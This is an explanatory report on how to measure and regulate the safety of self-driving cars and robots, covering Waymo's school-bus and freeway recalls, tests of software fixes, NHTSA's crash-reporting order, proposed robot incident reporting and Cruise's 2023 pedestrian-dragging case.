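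The district demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Waymo refused. Tanya Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, then asked the company in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025) whether it had stopped driving during those hours, whether it had a fix, and whether it would file a recall. Waymo decided on a recall on 2 December and filed it eight days later for 3,067 vehicles. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, also cited "12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers" in a statement quoted in Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), but parents can't tell from that average whether a Waymo will stop for a school bus.

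Some of the cars may not have received the fix when the five late violations occurred, which makes those violations weaker evidence against it. However, Waymo's filing links only 12 citations to the fault, so at least seven of the district's 19 violations either led to no citation or had some other cause.

More violations followed. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that in early December the district lent Waymo a car park and seven buses from different manufacturers. Waymo brought two cars and collected data for four hours. Kris Hafezizadeh, the district's transport director, said Waymo's cars committed two or three more violations after that. The total had reached 24 by mid-January.

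The best-documented case happened at 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how an empty Waymo stopped correctly for a bus that was picking up children. Three human drivers passed the bus. The car sent a remote agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth driver passed before the agent answered "No". The car then drove past the extended stop arms, and another human driver followed it.

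The November update couldn't have prevented this, because the car had already stopped and the agent made the mistake. The NTSB hasn't yet determined a probable cause for this incident or the others, and it would be wrong to blame the whole series on human error, as the headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) does.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA replaced its investigation of Waymo's school bus violations with a review, covering 2,895 vehicles, of whether the software fix was adequate. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo had finished installing the update. *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) notes that the agency's incident total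 is hidden and that opening a review isn't a finding against Waymo.

The majority of violations came after the fix, which shows that the update didn't end them but not that it made things worse. The faulty release was on the road for about two months before the update, and NHTSA kept investigating for nearly a year afterwards. If there were 20 incidents in the first period and 25 in the second, the majority would come after the fix, but the weekly rate would be much lower. Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*).

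### Are Waymo's cars worse than people around school buses?

Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's record at school buses is perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers. He says Waymo has claimed the opposite. The comparison depends on Waymo's share of the driving around school buses. In Austin, cameras on the school district's 519 buses record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year. At 1.5 a week, Waymo's cars would commit about 54 in a 36-week school year, or nearly 0.8% of the total. That would make them ten times worse than average if they do 0.08% of the driving around those buses, but better than average if they do 2%.

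The right unit of exposure here is a car's encounter with a stopped school bus. Waymo could count these encounters for its own cars, and the bus cameras could count them for human drivers by recording those who stop as well as those who don't.

A reader of Koopman's article asks whether a car that is much safer overall but worse in a few rare situations might still be worth having. It might well be, but the district only asked Waymo to stop operating for about eight hours on school days. Koopman suggests narrower measures, such as putting safety drivers in the cars or using bus-tracking apps to avoid the buses. Any of these would have kept most of the benefit while Waymo worked on the fault.

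### Closed freeway lanes, twice

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, covers a fault in how its cars handle freeway construction zones. The affected software goes back to March 2022, and the report doesn't trace the fault to any one update. In April 2026, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars get information about planned closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction.

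Waymo took its cars off freeways again and decided on a recall in June. It said the software either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards. The update improved recognition, changed those priorities and made cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone. Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June.

From 1 October to 6 November, Waymo counted eight more incidents in closed lanes. On 6 November it sent out another update to reduce the cars' exposure to such lanes, but three days later three cars entered coned-off lanes, according to the filing quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). The next day, as Rivers describes, a Waymo drove onto the shoulder to get past police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock. California then banned the cars from its freeways, calling them "an imminent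 hazard to public safety", and Waymo stopped freeway driving nationwide.

| | June recall | November recall |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 3,871, all with the fifth-generation system | 4,488, with the fifth- or sixth-generation system |
| Stated problem | Driving at speed in freeway construction zones | Entering a closed freeway lane and continuing in it |
| Incidents described | 13 cars on three dates | 11 cars from 1 October to 9 November |
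| Who stopped freeway driving | Waymo | California, then Waymo in other states |
| Final fix | Missing from the first filing, described by 2 July | Still missing on 30 November |

Both recalls therefore began without a final fix. The November recall covers newer hardware and closed lanes in general, so a failed repair from June can't be the whole explanation for the sixth-generation cars' incidents. But the two problems overlap heavily, and incidents in construction zones resumed after a remedy meant to prevent them. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports no collisions or injuries from the later incidents, so they don't change the crash average either.

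### How a US software recall works

American carmakers don't need federal approval to release new driving software. If a maker decides that its vehicles have a safety defect, it has five working days to notify NHTSA. Its report must describe the defect, the number of vehicles, the events that led to the decision and the remedy. The maker must also tell the owners and fix the vehicles free of charge. A software fix doesn't require a trip to a garage. Waymo owns its cars, so it has no other owners to notify.

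A company can file a legal recall before or after it repairs the vehicles. Every affected Waymo had its school bus update more than three weeks before the company filed the recall. The filing still mattered because it put the cause and the dates on the public record and gave NHTSA a stated remedy to review. Waymo filed the flood recall first, and NHTSA (2026) noted in its reply that the remedy was still under development and told Waymo to file an amended report describing it. Until then, limits on where and when the cars could drive served as an interim remedy.

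NHTSA doesn't test a remedy before the maker uses it. If problems continue, the agency can open a recall query, as it did for the school buses. It can then demand data from the company and test repaired vehicles itself. A query can lead to another recall.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars because Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, didn't do enough to keep drivers paying attention. A wireless update added warnings and other controls. In April 2024 NHTSA opened a query into whether the update was adequate, citing its own early tests and crashes in updated cars. NHTSA soon listed 20 crashes in updated cars. It also objected that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse that part.

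Tesla could show that nearly every car had received the update, but this didn't show that drivers were paying more attention. A robot maker could have the same problem if its fix for a dangerous habit were a warning tone that owners could switch off. Twenty crashes also aren't enough to establish whether Tesla's update helped. NHTSA would need the miles driven with Autopilot in use before and after the update, and comparable crash counts for both periods.

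### A test for a fix

A fair test of a fix starts with the rate before it. In Austin this was λ = 1.5 violations per school week. If the fix did nothing and violations happen independently, the chance of seeing none in t weeks is

e^(−λt).

Setting this to 5% gives t ≈ 3/λ, the same rule of three that applies to release tests. Two school weeks without a violation would therefore be good evidence that the fix had some effect. But Waymo promised more than some effect. To support a claim that the fix has cut the rate by a fraction R, the clean period has to be

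t ≈ 3 / (λ(1 − R)).

| Claimed reduction | Violations a week if the claim is only just true | School weeks needed with none |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 1.5 | 2 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 4 |
| 90% | 0.15 | 20 |
| 99% | 0.015 | 200 |

Confirming a 99% reduction from Austin's school buses alone would be impractical, because 200 school weeks is more than five school years. The starting rate is also uncertain because it is based on only 19 violations. The true rate could plausibly have been as low as 0.9 a week, which would raise the first requirement from two weeks to more than three. Even a good fix may not be perfect, and if the test allows one violation, confirming a 90% reduction takes about 32 weeks.

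The effect of a fix should be measured from the date every car has it, which in Austin was 17 November, not the day Waymo sent its letter. Between 20 November and mid-January, a period with four or five weeks of school, the district's total rose by five. At the old rate it would have risen by about seven, and chance would still have produced a rise of five or fewer about 30% of the time. The record is therefore consistent with a fix that did nothing and with one that halved the rate.

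Waymo's record since March is much better evidence. Schools were open for roughly 20 weeks between the end of March and NHTSA's review, and at the old rate there would have been about 30 violations in that time. If Austin's cameras recorded none, the rate has almost certainly fallen by at least 90%. But there could have been violations that didn't lead to citations, and NHTSA hasn't published the dates of the incidents it counted.

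The count should cover every illegal pass, whatever caused it. Even if Waymo fully repaired the fault in its August release, the remote agent's answer in January would still have put children at risk. A company that counts only failures traced to the known fault can report that its fix worked perfectly while its vehicles keep making illegal passes for other reasons.

Someone other than the company should count the violations. Most of the evidence came from Austin because its school buses have cameras, while Koopman notes that reports from Atlanta depended on people who happened to be watching. The monitoring also has to stay the same before and after a fix. If a district installs cameras in the same week as the fix, recorded violations may rise even though the cars have improved, and if it switches off half its cameras, recorded violations may fall by half without any improvement in the cars.

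### Getting enough evidence while the public is protected

Weeks are a crude measure of exposure because the fleet may double in size or schools may close for the summer. If Austin's Waymos met 300 stopped school buses a week, the old rate would be one violation in 200 encounters. Waymo would then need 6,000 encounters without a violation to confirm a 90% reduction.

These figures show that the four hours in the car park could prove little. Even if the two cars had passed the seven buses 100 times, they would have had a 61% chance of making no mistake with the old fault still present. Such a session is still worth holding, because it could help engineers learn what different buses' lights look like.

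Cars that are kept away from school buses produce no evidence about how they behave around them, but supervised driving can provide it. Waymo could have kept its driverless cars off the road during school hours and sent 20 cars with specialists aboard to follow bus routes. If each car met 15 stopped buses a day, they would reach 6,000 encounters in 20 school days instead of 20 weeks. The specialists would stop the cars from passing the buses, and engineers would count each intervention that prevented a violation. The remote agents would need to take part as usual, because the test has to check their answers too.

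The arithmetic also assumes that failures are independent, but the freeway incidents weren't. Seven cars entered construction lanes on one day in May, probably because they met the same kind of closure under similar conditions. A thousand safe passes through one well-marked construction site are much weaker evidence than one safe pass through each of a thousand different sites. Waymo should therefore count closures as well as cars, and include closures with many layouts of cones, signs and barriers.

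The outside count has to continue after each update, even if a fix has already passed the test. The incidents in the November recall began more than three months after Waymo resumed freeway driving. If there were none in between, the June fix may have looked successful all summer. The August 2025 release created a fault, and a later release can bring one back.

### What a robot fleet could count

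Robots have no equivalent of the mile, and each candidate unit can make a dangerous robot look safe.

| Unit of exposure | Useful for | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Hours switched on | Falls, fires and breakdowns | Hours spent standing idle lower the rate. |
| Tasks completed | Comparing two versions on the same work | Easy tasks outnumber the dangerous ones. |
| Hours with a person within reach | Collisions and crushed fingers | The robot may fail to notice the person. |
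| Hazardous actions, such as carrying hot liquid | Checking a fix for one known fault | Someone has to have identified the hazard. |

General injury rates should probably be calculated per hour that a robot works with a person within reach. A robot working alone in a warehouse at night can't hit anyone, so including its hours would make the rate understate the risk to the day shift. Makers should also publish total hours, so that outsiders can see how much of the work happened near people.

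Robots in warehouses and factories can also be compared with human workers. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 2.4 recordable injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers in private industry in 2023. A hundred full-time workers put in about 200,000 hours a year, so the rate is about one case per 83,000 hours. The hypothetical fleet of 1,000 robots, each doing 300 three-minute tasks a day, works 15,000 hours daily. It would need to work about 250,000 hours, or 17 days, without injuring anyone to show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower than the human one.

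That result would look better than it is, because the official figure includes workers who hurt their own backs, while the robot's record includes only people the robot hurt. A fairer comparison would use all injuries at a site per 100,000 boxes moved, before and after the robots arrived, alongside the same figures from similar sites without robots. It would reflect both any injuries prevented by robots taking over heavy lifting and any injuries among staff who had to work faster to keep up with them.

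Robots should be compared with people doing the same mix of work, just as Waymo compares its cars with people driving in the same places. Suppose workers injure someone once per 100,000 hours when stocking low shelves and ten times per 100,000 hours when working on ladders, and they spend a fifth of their time on ladders. Their overall rate is 2.8 per 100,000 hours. A robot that only stocks low shelves and injures someone twice per 100,000 hours is twice as dangerous as a person doing the same job, even though its rate is lower than the workers' overall rate. Differences in reporting can also distort the comparison. A robot's force sensors may log every bump, whereas workers rarely report a bruise, so comparisons should start with injuries serious enough to need treatment.

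None of these averages would reveal a repeated fault like the one in Austin, so each known fault needs its own count. Suppose that in one week the warehouse robots lift bags 12,000 times with a person nearby, and swing a bag dangerously close to someone 6 times, or once in every 2,000 lifts. To confirm that an update has cut that rate by 90%, the maker needs 60,000 such lifts without a dangerous swing, which would take five weeks at the usual pace. For an outside check, the site's safety staff could count the dangerous swings using the warehouse's own ceiling cameras. Until the test is complete, most of the fleet would lift bags only with nobody nearby, while supervised robots did the test lifts, with dummies in place of people for the riskiest movements.

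Injury rates are harder to measure in homes. US hospitals supply data on injuries involving household products, but those records don't include how many hours people spent cooking or carrying laundry, so they can't be used to calculate a rate per hour. Homes also have no ceiling cameras or safety staff. Robot makers could pay a random sample of households to keep an injury diary for a few months before the robot arrives and to continue it afterward. The diaries would provide a baseline for small injuries, but measuring rare severe ones would take far too many households.

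## Reporting incidents

Injury rates and household diaries take months to produce. When a machine hurts someone, regulators need to know within days, while the company still has the recordings and other machines may still be running the same software. The United States has required such reports from self-driving companies since 2021 but has no equivalent rule for robots.

### The US crash-reporting order

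NHTSA used to learn about crashes involving automated driving haphazardly, from media reports, local police or companies that chose to get in touch. In June 2021 it issued Standing General Order 2021-01, which requires named companies to report these crashes. The order now names 106 manufacturers and operators, and does not require car owners to report. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), covers crashes on public roads involving automated driving systems or Level 2 driver assistance, which both steers and controls speed.

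| What happened | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a person taken to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist struck | Within five days | Within five days |
| A vehicle towed away | Within five days | No report |
| Damage likely to exceed $1,000 | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Less damage, but the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
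| A near miss | No report | No report |

The $1,000 threshold therefore mainly removes light bumps where another driver hits the automated car. The five-day deadline starts when the company receives notice of the crash, and a customer complaint, news story or lawsuit counts as notice even if nobody has verified it. A company must also report a crash that its car's braking or steering allegedly helped cause, even if the car touched nothing. Fines can reach $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series.

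A crash counts if the system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before it. If a car using driver assistance drifts towards a barrier and the driver grabs the wheel two seconds before impact, the company can't avoid reporting the crash by saying that a human was driving. The rule also covers failed attempts to switch the system on. It inevitably includes some crashes that the software did nothing to cause, so a report isn't evidence of fault. NHTSA defends the 30-second window in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) as an allowance for handover time and confusion about who is in control.

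### From one day to five

NHTSA first amended the order in August 2021, when it also opened an online reporting portal. Its *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023) took effect in May 2023. That version gave companies one day to report a death, a hospital-treated injury or a crash involving a pedestrian or cyclist, and ten days to send an update. They had five days if the only trigger was an airbag deployment or a tow-away. They also had to report every crash involving an automated driving system, however minor, and file a report each month even if they had nothing to report.

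The version that took effect on 16 June 2025 gave companies five days to report incidents in all the serious categories and introduced the $1,000 threshold. It dropped the ten-day updates, most duplicate reports, and monthly reports from companies with nothing to report. It also stopped requiring companies to report a driver-assistance crash just because a vehicle was towed away. Companies now update a report the following month, and only if they have learned something new.

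NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains that the one-day deadline forced companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, while the agency's follow-up often didn't start for several days. Companies also tended to contact NHTSA directly about notable crashes. A five-day deadline is reasonable for cars whose software changes every few weeks. A robot fleet could replace its policy many times in five days, which makes keeping the old versions even more important.

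The current order runs until April 2028. In May 2026 NHTSA decided to keep it unchanged and asked the White House budget office for permission to collect the reports for three more years. The agency also plans to write the order into its regulations, which would make the reporting duty more permanent. It was still developing the proposal in July, according to its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). The law firm Sidley has said the new rule would largely keep the existing requirements but might widen them.

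### What the crash reports can't show

From mid-June to the end of 2025, NHTSA received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems and 787 involving Level 2 systems. By July 2026, its contacts with companies had contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls. The reporting order therefore helps NHTSA find safety problems, but the totals are a poor guide to which type of system is safer.

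One reason is that companies don't have to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles drive. Another is that some companies don't learn about all of their vehicles' crashes. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that a robotaxi usually records a crash in detail, but the maker of a privately owned car may hear nothing unless the owner calls. In this invented comparison, two makers' driver-assistance systems each cover 100 million miles.

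| | Maker A | Maker B |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes that meet the order's conditions | 40 | 80 |
| Share the maker learns about | 95% | 30% |
| Reports filed | 38 | 24 |

Maker B has twice as many crashes but files fewer reports. The public data can also contain duplicates, because a carmaker and a software developer may both report the same crash if they hold different information. NHTSA tries to link these reports, but it can miss a match when a vehicle number is missing or wrong. Some companies have also mislabelled driver assistance as an automated driving system, or the reverse. Because companies must report allegations promptly, the first version of a report may be incomplete or wrong.

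When commenters asked NHTSA in 2026 to collect mileage, the agency replied that it designed the order to detect defects, not to support "apples-to-apples" comparisons, and that it can request mileage during an investigation. That is a weak reason to omit a figure that fleet operators already track. Reporting a monthly mileage total for each software version would add little work and make the reports far more useful.

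Because of the extra burden, the agency also declined to require reports of near misses, which leaves a larger gap. None of Waymo's illegal school bus passes in Austin met the order's definition of a crash, so the cars could put children at risk for months without Waymo having to file a crash report. NHTSA says it also watches complaints and media reports, and media reports did prompt its school bus investigation.

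### What companies may withhold

Companies may still ask NHTSA to keep three parts of a report confidential: the name of the software version, whether the vehicle was inside its operating domain, and the narrative of what happened. Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021) lists the same three for the first amended order, so the 2025 changes left this option in place. A company has to justify its request and mark the words in the narrative that it considers confidential. NHTSA sees the full report but withholds the marked parts from the public until its chief counsel decides whether the claim is valid.

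Outsiders most need these parts if the software keeps changing. In a hypothetical month, a fleet drives 3 million miles with its old version and has 6 crashes, then drives 1 million miles with a retrained version and has 8. The crash rate rises from 2 to 8 per million miles, but if the version is hidden, the public sees only a total of 14 crashes. Researchers can't reliably infer the version from the date of the update either, because NHTSA publishes the month of each crash but not the day.

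The operating domain matters for a similar reason. A crash inside the domain suggests that the car drove badly in conditions its maker had approved, while a crash outside it suggests that the limits failed to keep the car out of conditions that weren't approved, and that problem needs a different fix.

### Tesla's late reports

In August 2025 NHTSA opened an audit query into Tesla's compliance with the order. The agency had found numerous reports that Tesla filed several months or more after the crash, though most were due within one or five days of Tesla receiving notice of it. Tesla had submitted many of them in a single batch and others over time. It told NHTSA that a problem with its data collection had caused the delays and that it had since fixed the problem. The agency said it would examine the cause and extent of the delays, whether Tesla's reports were complete, and whether any crashes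 were still unreported.

Tesla's explanation is plausible, but the delay is just as serious. A company that can retrieve driving clips from millions of cars for training can still fail to pass its crash records to the people who file reports. By the time a report arrives months late, the software involved may no longer be running, and a regression may have reached many more cars. Reports also need to be complete. In 2023, the robotaxi company Cruise omitted from its first reports of a crash that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

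Robot makers could test their incident reporting by inserting staged incidents into the data stream and measuring how long each takes to reach the safety team. They could also compare the incidents their software detects with customer complaints and repair records to find some of the incidents it misses.

### The rules that cover robots today

NHTSA's order applies to road vehicles, so reports about robots fall under general rules for workplaces and products. Under these rules, different people must report different things.

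US employers must notify OSHA, the workplace-safety agency, within eight hours of a work-related death and within 24 hours of a hospital admission, an amputation or the loss of an eye. Most employers with more than ten workers must also keep a log of less severe injuries, including any that need more than first aid or involve a broken bone. The employer is responsible for these reports and records but may know little about the robot's software, and the standard form has no field for the software version.

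Makers, importers and sellers of products used in homes must report hazards to the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), even if nobody has been hurt. They have 24 hours to report after obtaining information that reasonably suggests a defect could create a substantial hazard, or that the product creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. A company can investigate before deciding whether to report, normally for up to ten working days. The law usually keeps company reports confidential until the agency acts or the company agrees to a remedy. Anyone can also report an injury or a risk of injury on the agency's public website, SaferProducts.gov.

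The European Union's General Product Safety Regulation, in application since December 2024, requires makers of consumer products to report accidents that cause death or serious health effects, and to notify authorities if they conclude that a product is dangerous. The EU's AI Act will also require companies to report serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems, including deaths and serious harm to health. They will have to report within 15 days of learning of an incident, or within ten if someone died.

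That duty doesn't yet apply to robots. The Act originally set August 2027 as the start date for high-risk AI built into regulated products, but EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to postpone it to 2 August 2028. Stand-alone high-risk systems have until 2 December 2027. The lawmakers also agreed to regulate AI in machinery mainly through the Machinery Regulation, which may leave many industrial robots outside the AI Act's incident rules.

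### A broken toe and a near miss

A hypothetical company sells the same humanoid robot to warehouses and homes. It retrains the robots' shared policy so that they turn faster while carrying things. The next morning, a warehouse robot turns with a crate that blocks its view, fails to detect a crouching worker and sets the crate on her foot, breaking a toe. That evening, a household robot with the same update turns while holding a hot pan, which passes 15 centimetres from a child's head. A parent presses the stop button, and nobody is hurt.

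| Rules | The broken toe | The near miss |
|---|---|---|
| US workplace | The employer logs it within seven days. It needn't notify OSHA quickly unless the hospital admits the worker. | Don't apply |
| US consumer products | Don't directly cover an injury at work, but the injury may be evidence of a defect in the home robot. | The maker must report if its information points to a serious hazard. The parent may also report. |
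| EU product safety | Don't cover robots used only at work, but the injury may show that the home robot is dangerous. | No accident report, but the maker must notify authorities if it concludes that the robot is dangerous. |
| EU AI Act, once the duty applies | A report only if the robot is in scope and a broken toe counts as serious harm | No report |
| NHTSA's order, if it covered robots | A report within five days, because the robot struck a person | No report |

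Workplace rules require the employer to record the toe injury, but OSHA may learn of it too late to help the child. A US warehouse with 100 or more workers has to send OSHA its injury details once a year, by 2 March. If the accident happened in mid-January 2027, OSHA might not see the entry until March 2028, and by then the company could have retrained the policy hundreds of times.

The consumer rules can cover the near miss with the pan, but only if the maker learns of it and takes it seriously. The maker may decide that it has nothing to report if it treats the near miss as an isolated mistake, even though connecting it with the toe incident would give good reason to suspect a dangerous update on every robot. None of these rules requires the warehouse to tell the maker about the toe incident, so the maker should require prompt reporting in its customer contracts.

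### How people have learned about humanoid incidents

The best-known humanoid incidents became public through videos and a lawsuit. In February 2025 a video spread online showing an H1, a humanoid made by the Chinese company Unitree, lurching towards spectators at a festival in China before staff pulled it back. The organisers called it a robot failure. In July 2025 Cix Liv, who runs robot-fighting events, posted a video of another H1 thrashing while it hung from a support. Liv said his team had run a whole-body policy while the robot's feet were off the ground. If so, this was distribution shift, because the policy had been trained to balance on a floor.

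In March 2026, diners filmed staff struggling to restrain a dancing humanoid robot as it scattered tableware at a Haidilao restaurant in Cupertino, California. The restaurant denied that the robot had malfunctioned and said staff had moved it closer to a table than usual at a guest's request. If so, the problem was with the operating domain. All three videos show what a bystander could see, but not which software the robot was running or how often the same thing had happened before.

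Figure's former head of product safety, Robert Gruendel, has made more serious allegations. He sued the company in a US federal court in November 2025. According to CNBC, he alleges that Figure fired him after he warned executives that its robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. He also alleges that a malfunctioning robot had cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door. Figure said it had dismissed him for poor performance, and called his allegations falsehoods that it would discredit in court.

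The suit is one side's account and doesn't establish that the robots were unsafe. But even if a robot did gash the refrigerator door as Gruendel describes, no US rule would automatically have required a report, because the damage wasn't a workplace injury. The public heard about the allegation only because an employee lost his job and sued.

### How aviation collects near misses

In October 1974 a United Airlines crew flying into Washington misunderstood the approach procedure, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach other airlines. Six weeks later, TWA Flight 514 made a similar descent and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

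In 1975 the US aviation regulator, the FAA, set up a programme for reporting such near misses. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports. NASA's staff remove identifying details before adding a report to a public database. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the FAA. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

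The FAA has since extended confidentiality to other shared safety information. *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports* (Ryan, 2026) describes an October 2026 order that generally exempts information given to a government-industry safety team from public-records requests. The exemption does not cover reckless conduct or deliberate falsification, and the FAA can publish findings with identifying details removed.

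Voluntary reports can reveal a hazard but can't measure its rate, because nobody knows how many incidents go unreported. Aviation's voluntary reporting also depends on pilots noticing what went wrong. An incident with a household robot may have no witness except a child, so these robots would need automatic reports as well as human ones.

The legal protection given to pilots encourages them to report their own errors. Copying it directly for robots would be a mistake, because the company that trained a robot already has recordings of the robot's errors, and giving that company immunity could shield a dangerous product. Remote operators, data labellers, warehouse workers and engineers who see near misses need protection because they may fear for their jobs. They could report to an independent body that removes their names before contacting the maker.

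### A report form for robots

A useful form would link each event to a software version and to how much work that version had done. A report on the household near miss might look like this.

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Event | A hot pan passed 15 cm from a child's head. A parent stopped the robot. No injury. |
| Place and people | Private kitchen, one adult, one child under five |
| Robot | Home model, left gripper replaced in March |
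| Policy version | H-52, installed nine hours earlier, replacing H-51 |
| Task | "Put the pan in the sink" |
| Operating domain | Outside it, because a child was within two metres of a hot load |
| Control | The policy controlled the robot for the previous 30 seconds, with no remote operator connected. |
| Safety limits | The distance limit failed to act. The robot stopped 0.6 seconds after the button press. |
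| Exposure | H-52 had worked 4,100 hours on 800 robots, including 900 hours with a person within reach. |
| Response | After three hours, the maker barred all robots from carrying hot items. It preserved H-52 and the recordings. |

If the warehouse filed the same form, both reports would list H-52 and a turn with a load that blocked the view, so an investigator could connect them within minutes. The control field uses NHTSA's 30-second rule because a remote operator might take over just before an impact.

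The form also needs a clear definition of a near miss, or each company will choose its own. A report could be compulsory when a person or a safety limit stops the robot and a simulation predicts that it would otherwise have made harmful contact with someone within the next second. Credible complaints should count too, even if the robot detected nothing.

Companies will object to the burden. NHTSA estimates that a crash report takes two hours of staff time, at an average labour cost of about $126 an hour, or roughly $250 per report. That is a small cost for reporting an injury, but it would add up if near misses were frequent. If the invented fleet of 1,000 robots only just met its limit of one harmful event in 10,000 tasks, it would have about 30 events a day, and full reports would take 60 staff hours. The robot's log could fill in most of the fields. If a person then needed five minutes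 to check each report, the daily total would fall to two and a half hours. Makers could report injuries within five days and send near misses in a monthly file, unless a near miss pointed to a fault that could seriously hurt someone.

The secrecy objection is strongest for the narrative, which might describe a customer's factory or a family's home, and much weaker for the software version. If the maker always uses the same code for a version, such as H-52, outsiders can group incidents by version without learning anything about how the policy works. Exposure figures could reveal how many robots a small company has in service, but the public can't judge an incident count without them. A regulator could publish totals quarterly and withhold the name of a site that only a few robots serve.

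Liability is harder to deal with, because a company that files a detailed report may be writing evidence for the next lawsuit, and its lawyers may advise it to disclose as little as possible. The law could state that a report isn't an admission of fault, since NHTSA already requires companies to report allegations they dispute. It could also keep descriptions of near misses confidential while making public their number, severity and software version. Injury reports should get less protection, and false or deliberately incomplete reports should get none. Protection for a report needn't extend to the robot's logs, so an injured person could still ask a court for them.

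## Telling regulators and the public about a system that keeps changing

A report form helps only if the company fills it in completely. In October 2023 Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, left the worst part of a crash out of its reports to regulators. The car's driving and the company's disclosure were separate failures.

### How a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian

At about 9:29 pm on 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless Cruise car. The engineering firm Exponent reconstructed the next few seconds in an appendix to an investigation report that Cruise (2024) commissioned and later made public.

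The woman landed in the lane 0.78 seconds before the Cruise car reached her. The car began braking 0.25 seconds before impact and hit her at 18.6 mph. It would have had to start braking the moment she landed to miss her, and Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. The software had tracked the woman and the Nissan but hadn't accounted for a possible collision between them.

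The car stopped with the woman underneath it, then started moving again. Its software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over, as programmed, instead of making an emergency stop. It was already in the outermost lane, but a map error kept it from recognising this. The car dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. It stopped only because one wheel was turning out of step with the others, which the software treated as a fault. A side camera showed her legs the whole time. According to Exponent, an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and wouldn't have driven on without checking.

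Pulling over is usually a sensible way to reach a minimal risk condition, but here it caused further harm because the car had misjudged what it hit. A robot could make a similar mistake by starting to sit down while someone's arm is trapped in its knee joint.

### What Cruise disclosed

At 3:45 the next morning, a Cruise manager posted on an internal channel that the car had moved with the woman underneath. More than 100 employees knew this before the company began briefing officials later that day. Cruise planned to play the full 45-second video and let it "speak for itself".

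| Who | What Cruise told or showed them |
|---|---|
| News media | A clip that ended just before the Cruise car hit the woman |
| City transport, police and fire officials | The full video on 3 October. They replayed it several times, and Cruise confirmed the second movement when they asked. |
| California DMV, which issues permits for driverless cars | Nobody mentioned the dragging at the 3 October meeting, and connection problems may have interrupted the video. |
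| NHTSA | Nobody mentioned the dragging on the 3 October call, and that part of the video didn't play. Cruise sent the full video later that day but left the dragging out of its written reports until 3 November. |
| California's utilities regulator | Nobody mentioned the dragging on the 3 October call. On 19 October Cruise sent the video with a written answer that described the pullover but not the dragging. |

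The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October for two reasons. It considered the car's behaviour after the impact dangerous, and said Cruise's omission had made it harder to judge the cars' safety. Cruise's driverless cars had stayed on the road in the three weeks since the crash, and another person could have ended up under one of them.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which conducted the investigation for Cruise, didn't find that anyone had intended to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, an "us versus them" attitude and a fixation on correcting early news stories that had left out the Nissan. But its clients were Cruise and GM, and it didn't interview the regulators. Smith (2024) notes that its account omits GM's internal discussions. Later that year Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or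 influence its investigation, according to the Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

Cruise paid a $500,000 criminal fine under that agreement, which deferred prosecution for three years. It also paid NHTSA $1.5 million. Claims Journal (2024) reports that California's utilities regulator fined it the maximum of $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days it withheld information. These penalties, which total about $2.1 million, were all for the disclosure failure. Because of the driving failure, Cruise also recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software, according to Newsday, and paid the woman $8 million, according to SFist's *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian-Dragging Incident, But Avoids Independent Investigation* (2024).

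In December 2024 GM (2024) announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxis, citing the time and money they would need. The crash had kept Cruise from running paid driverless rides for more than a year, so it probably contributed to the decision, but GM also had commercial reasons. NHTSA later closed its safety investigation, partly because Cruise's software was no longer driving on public roads.

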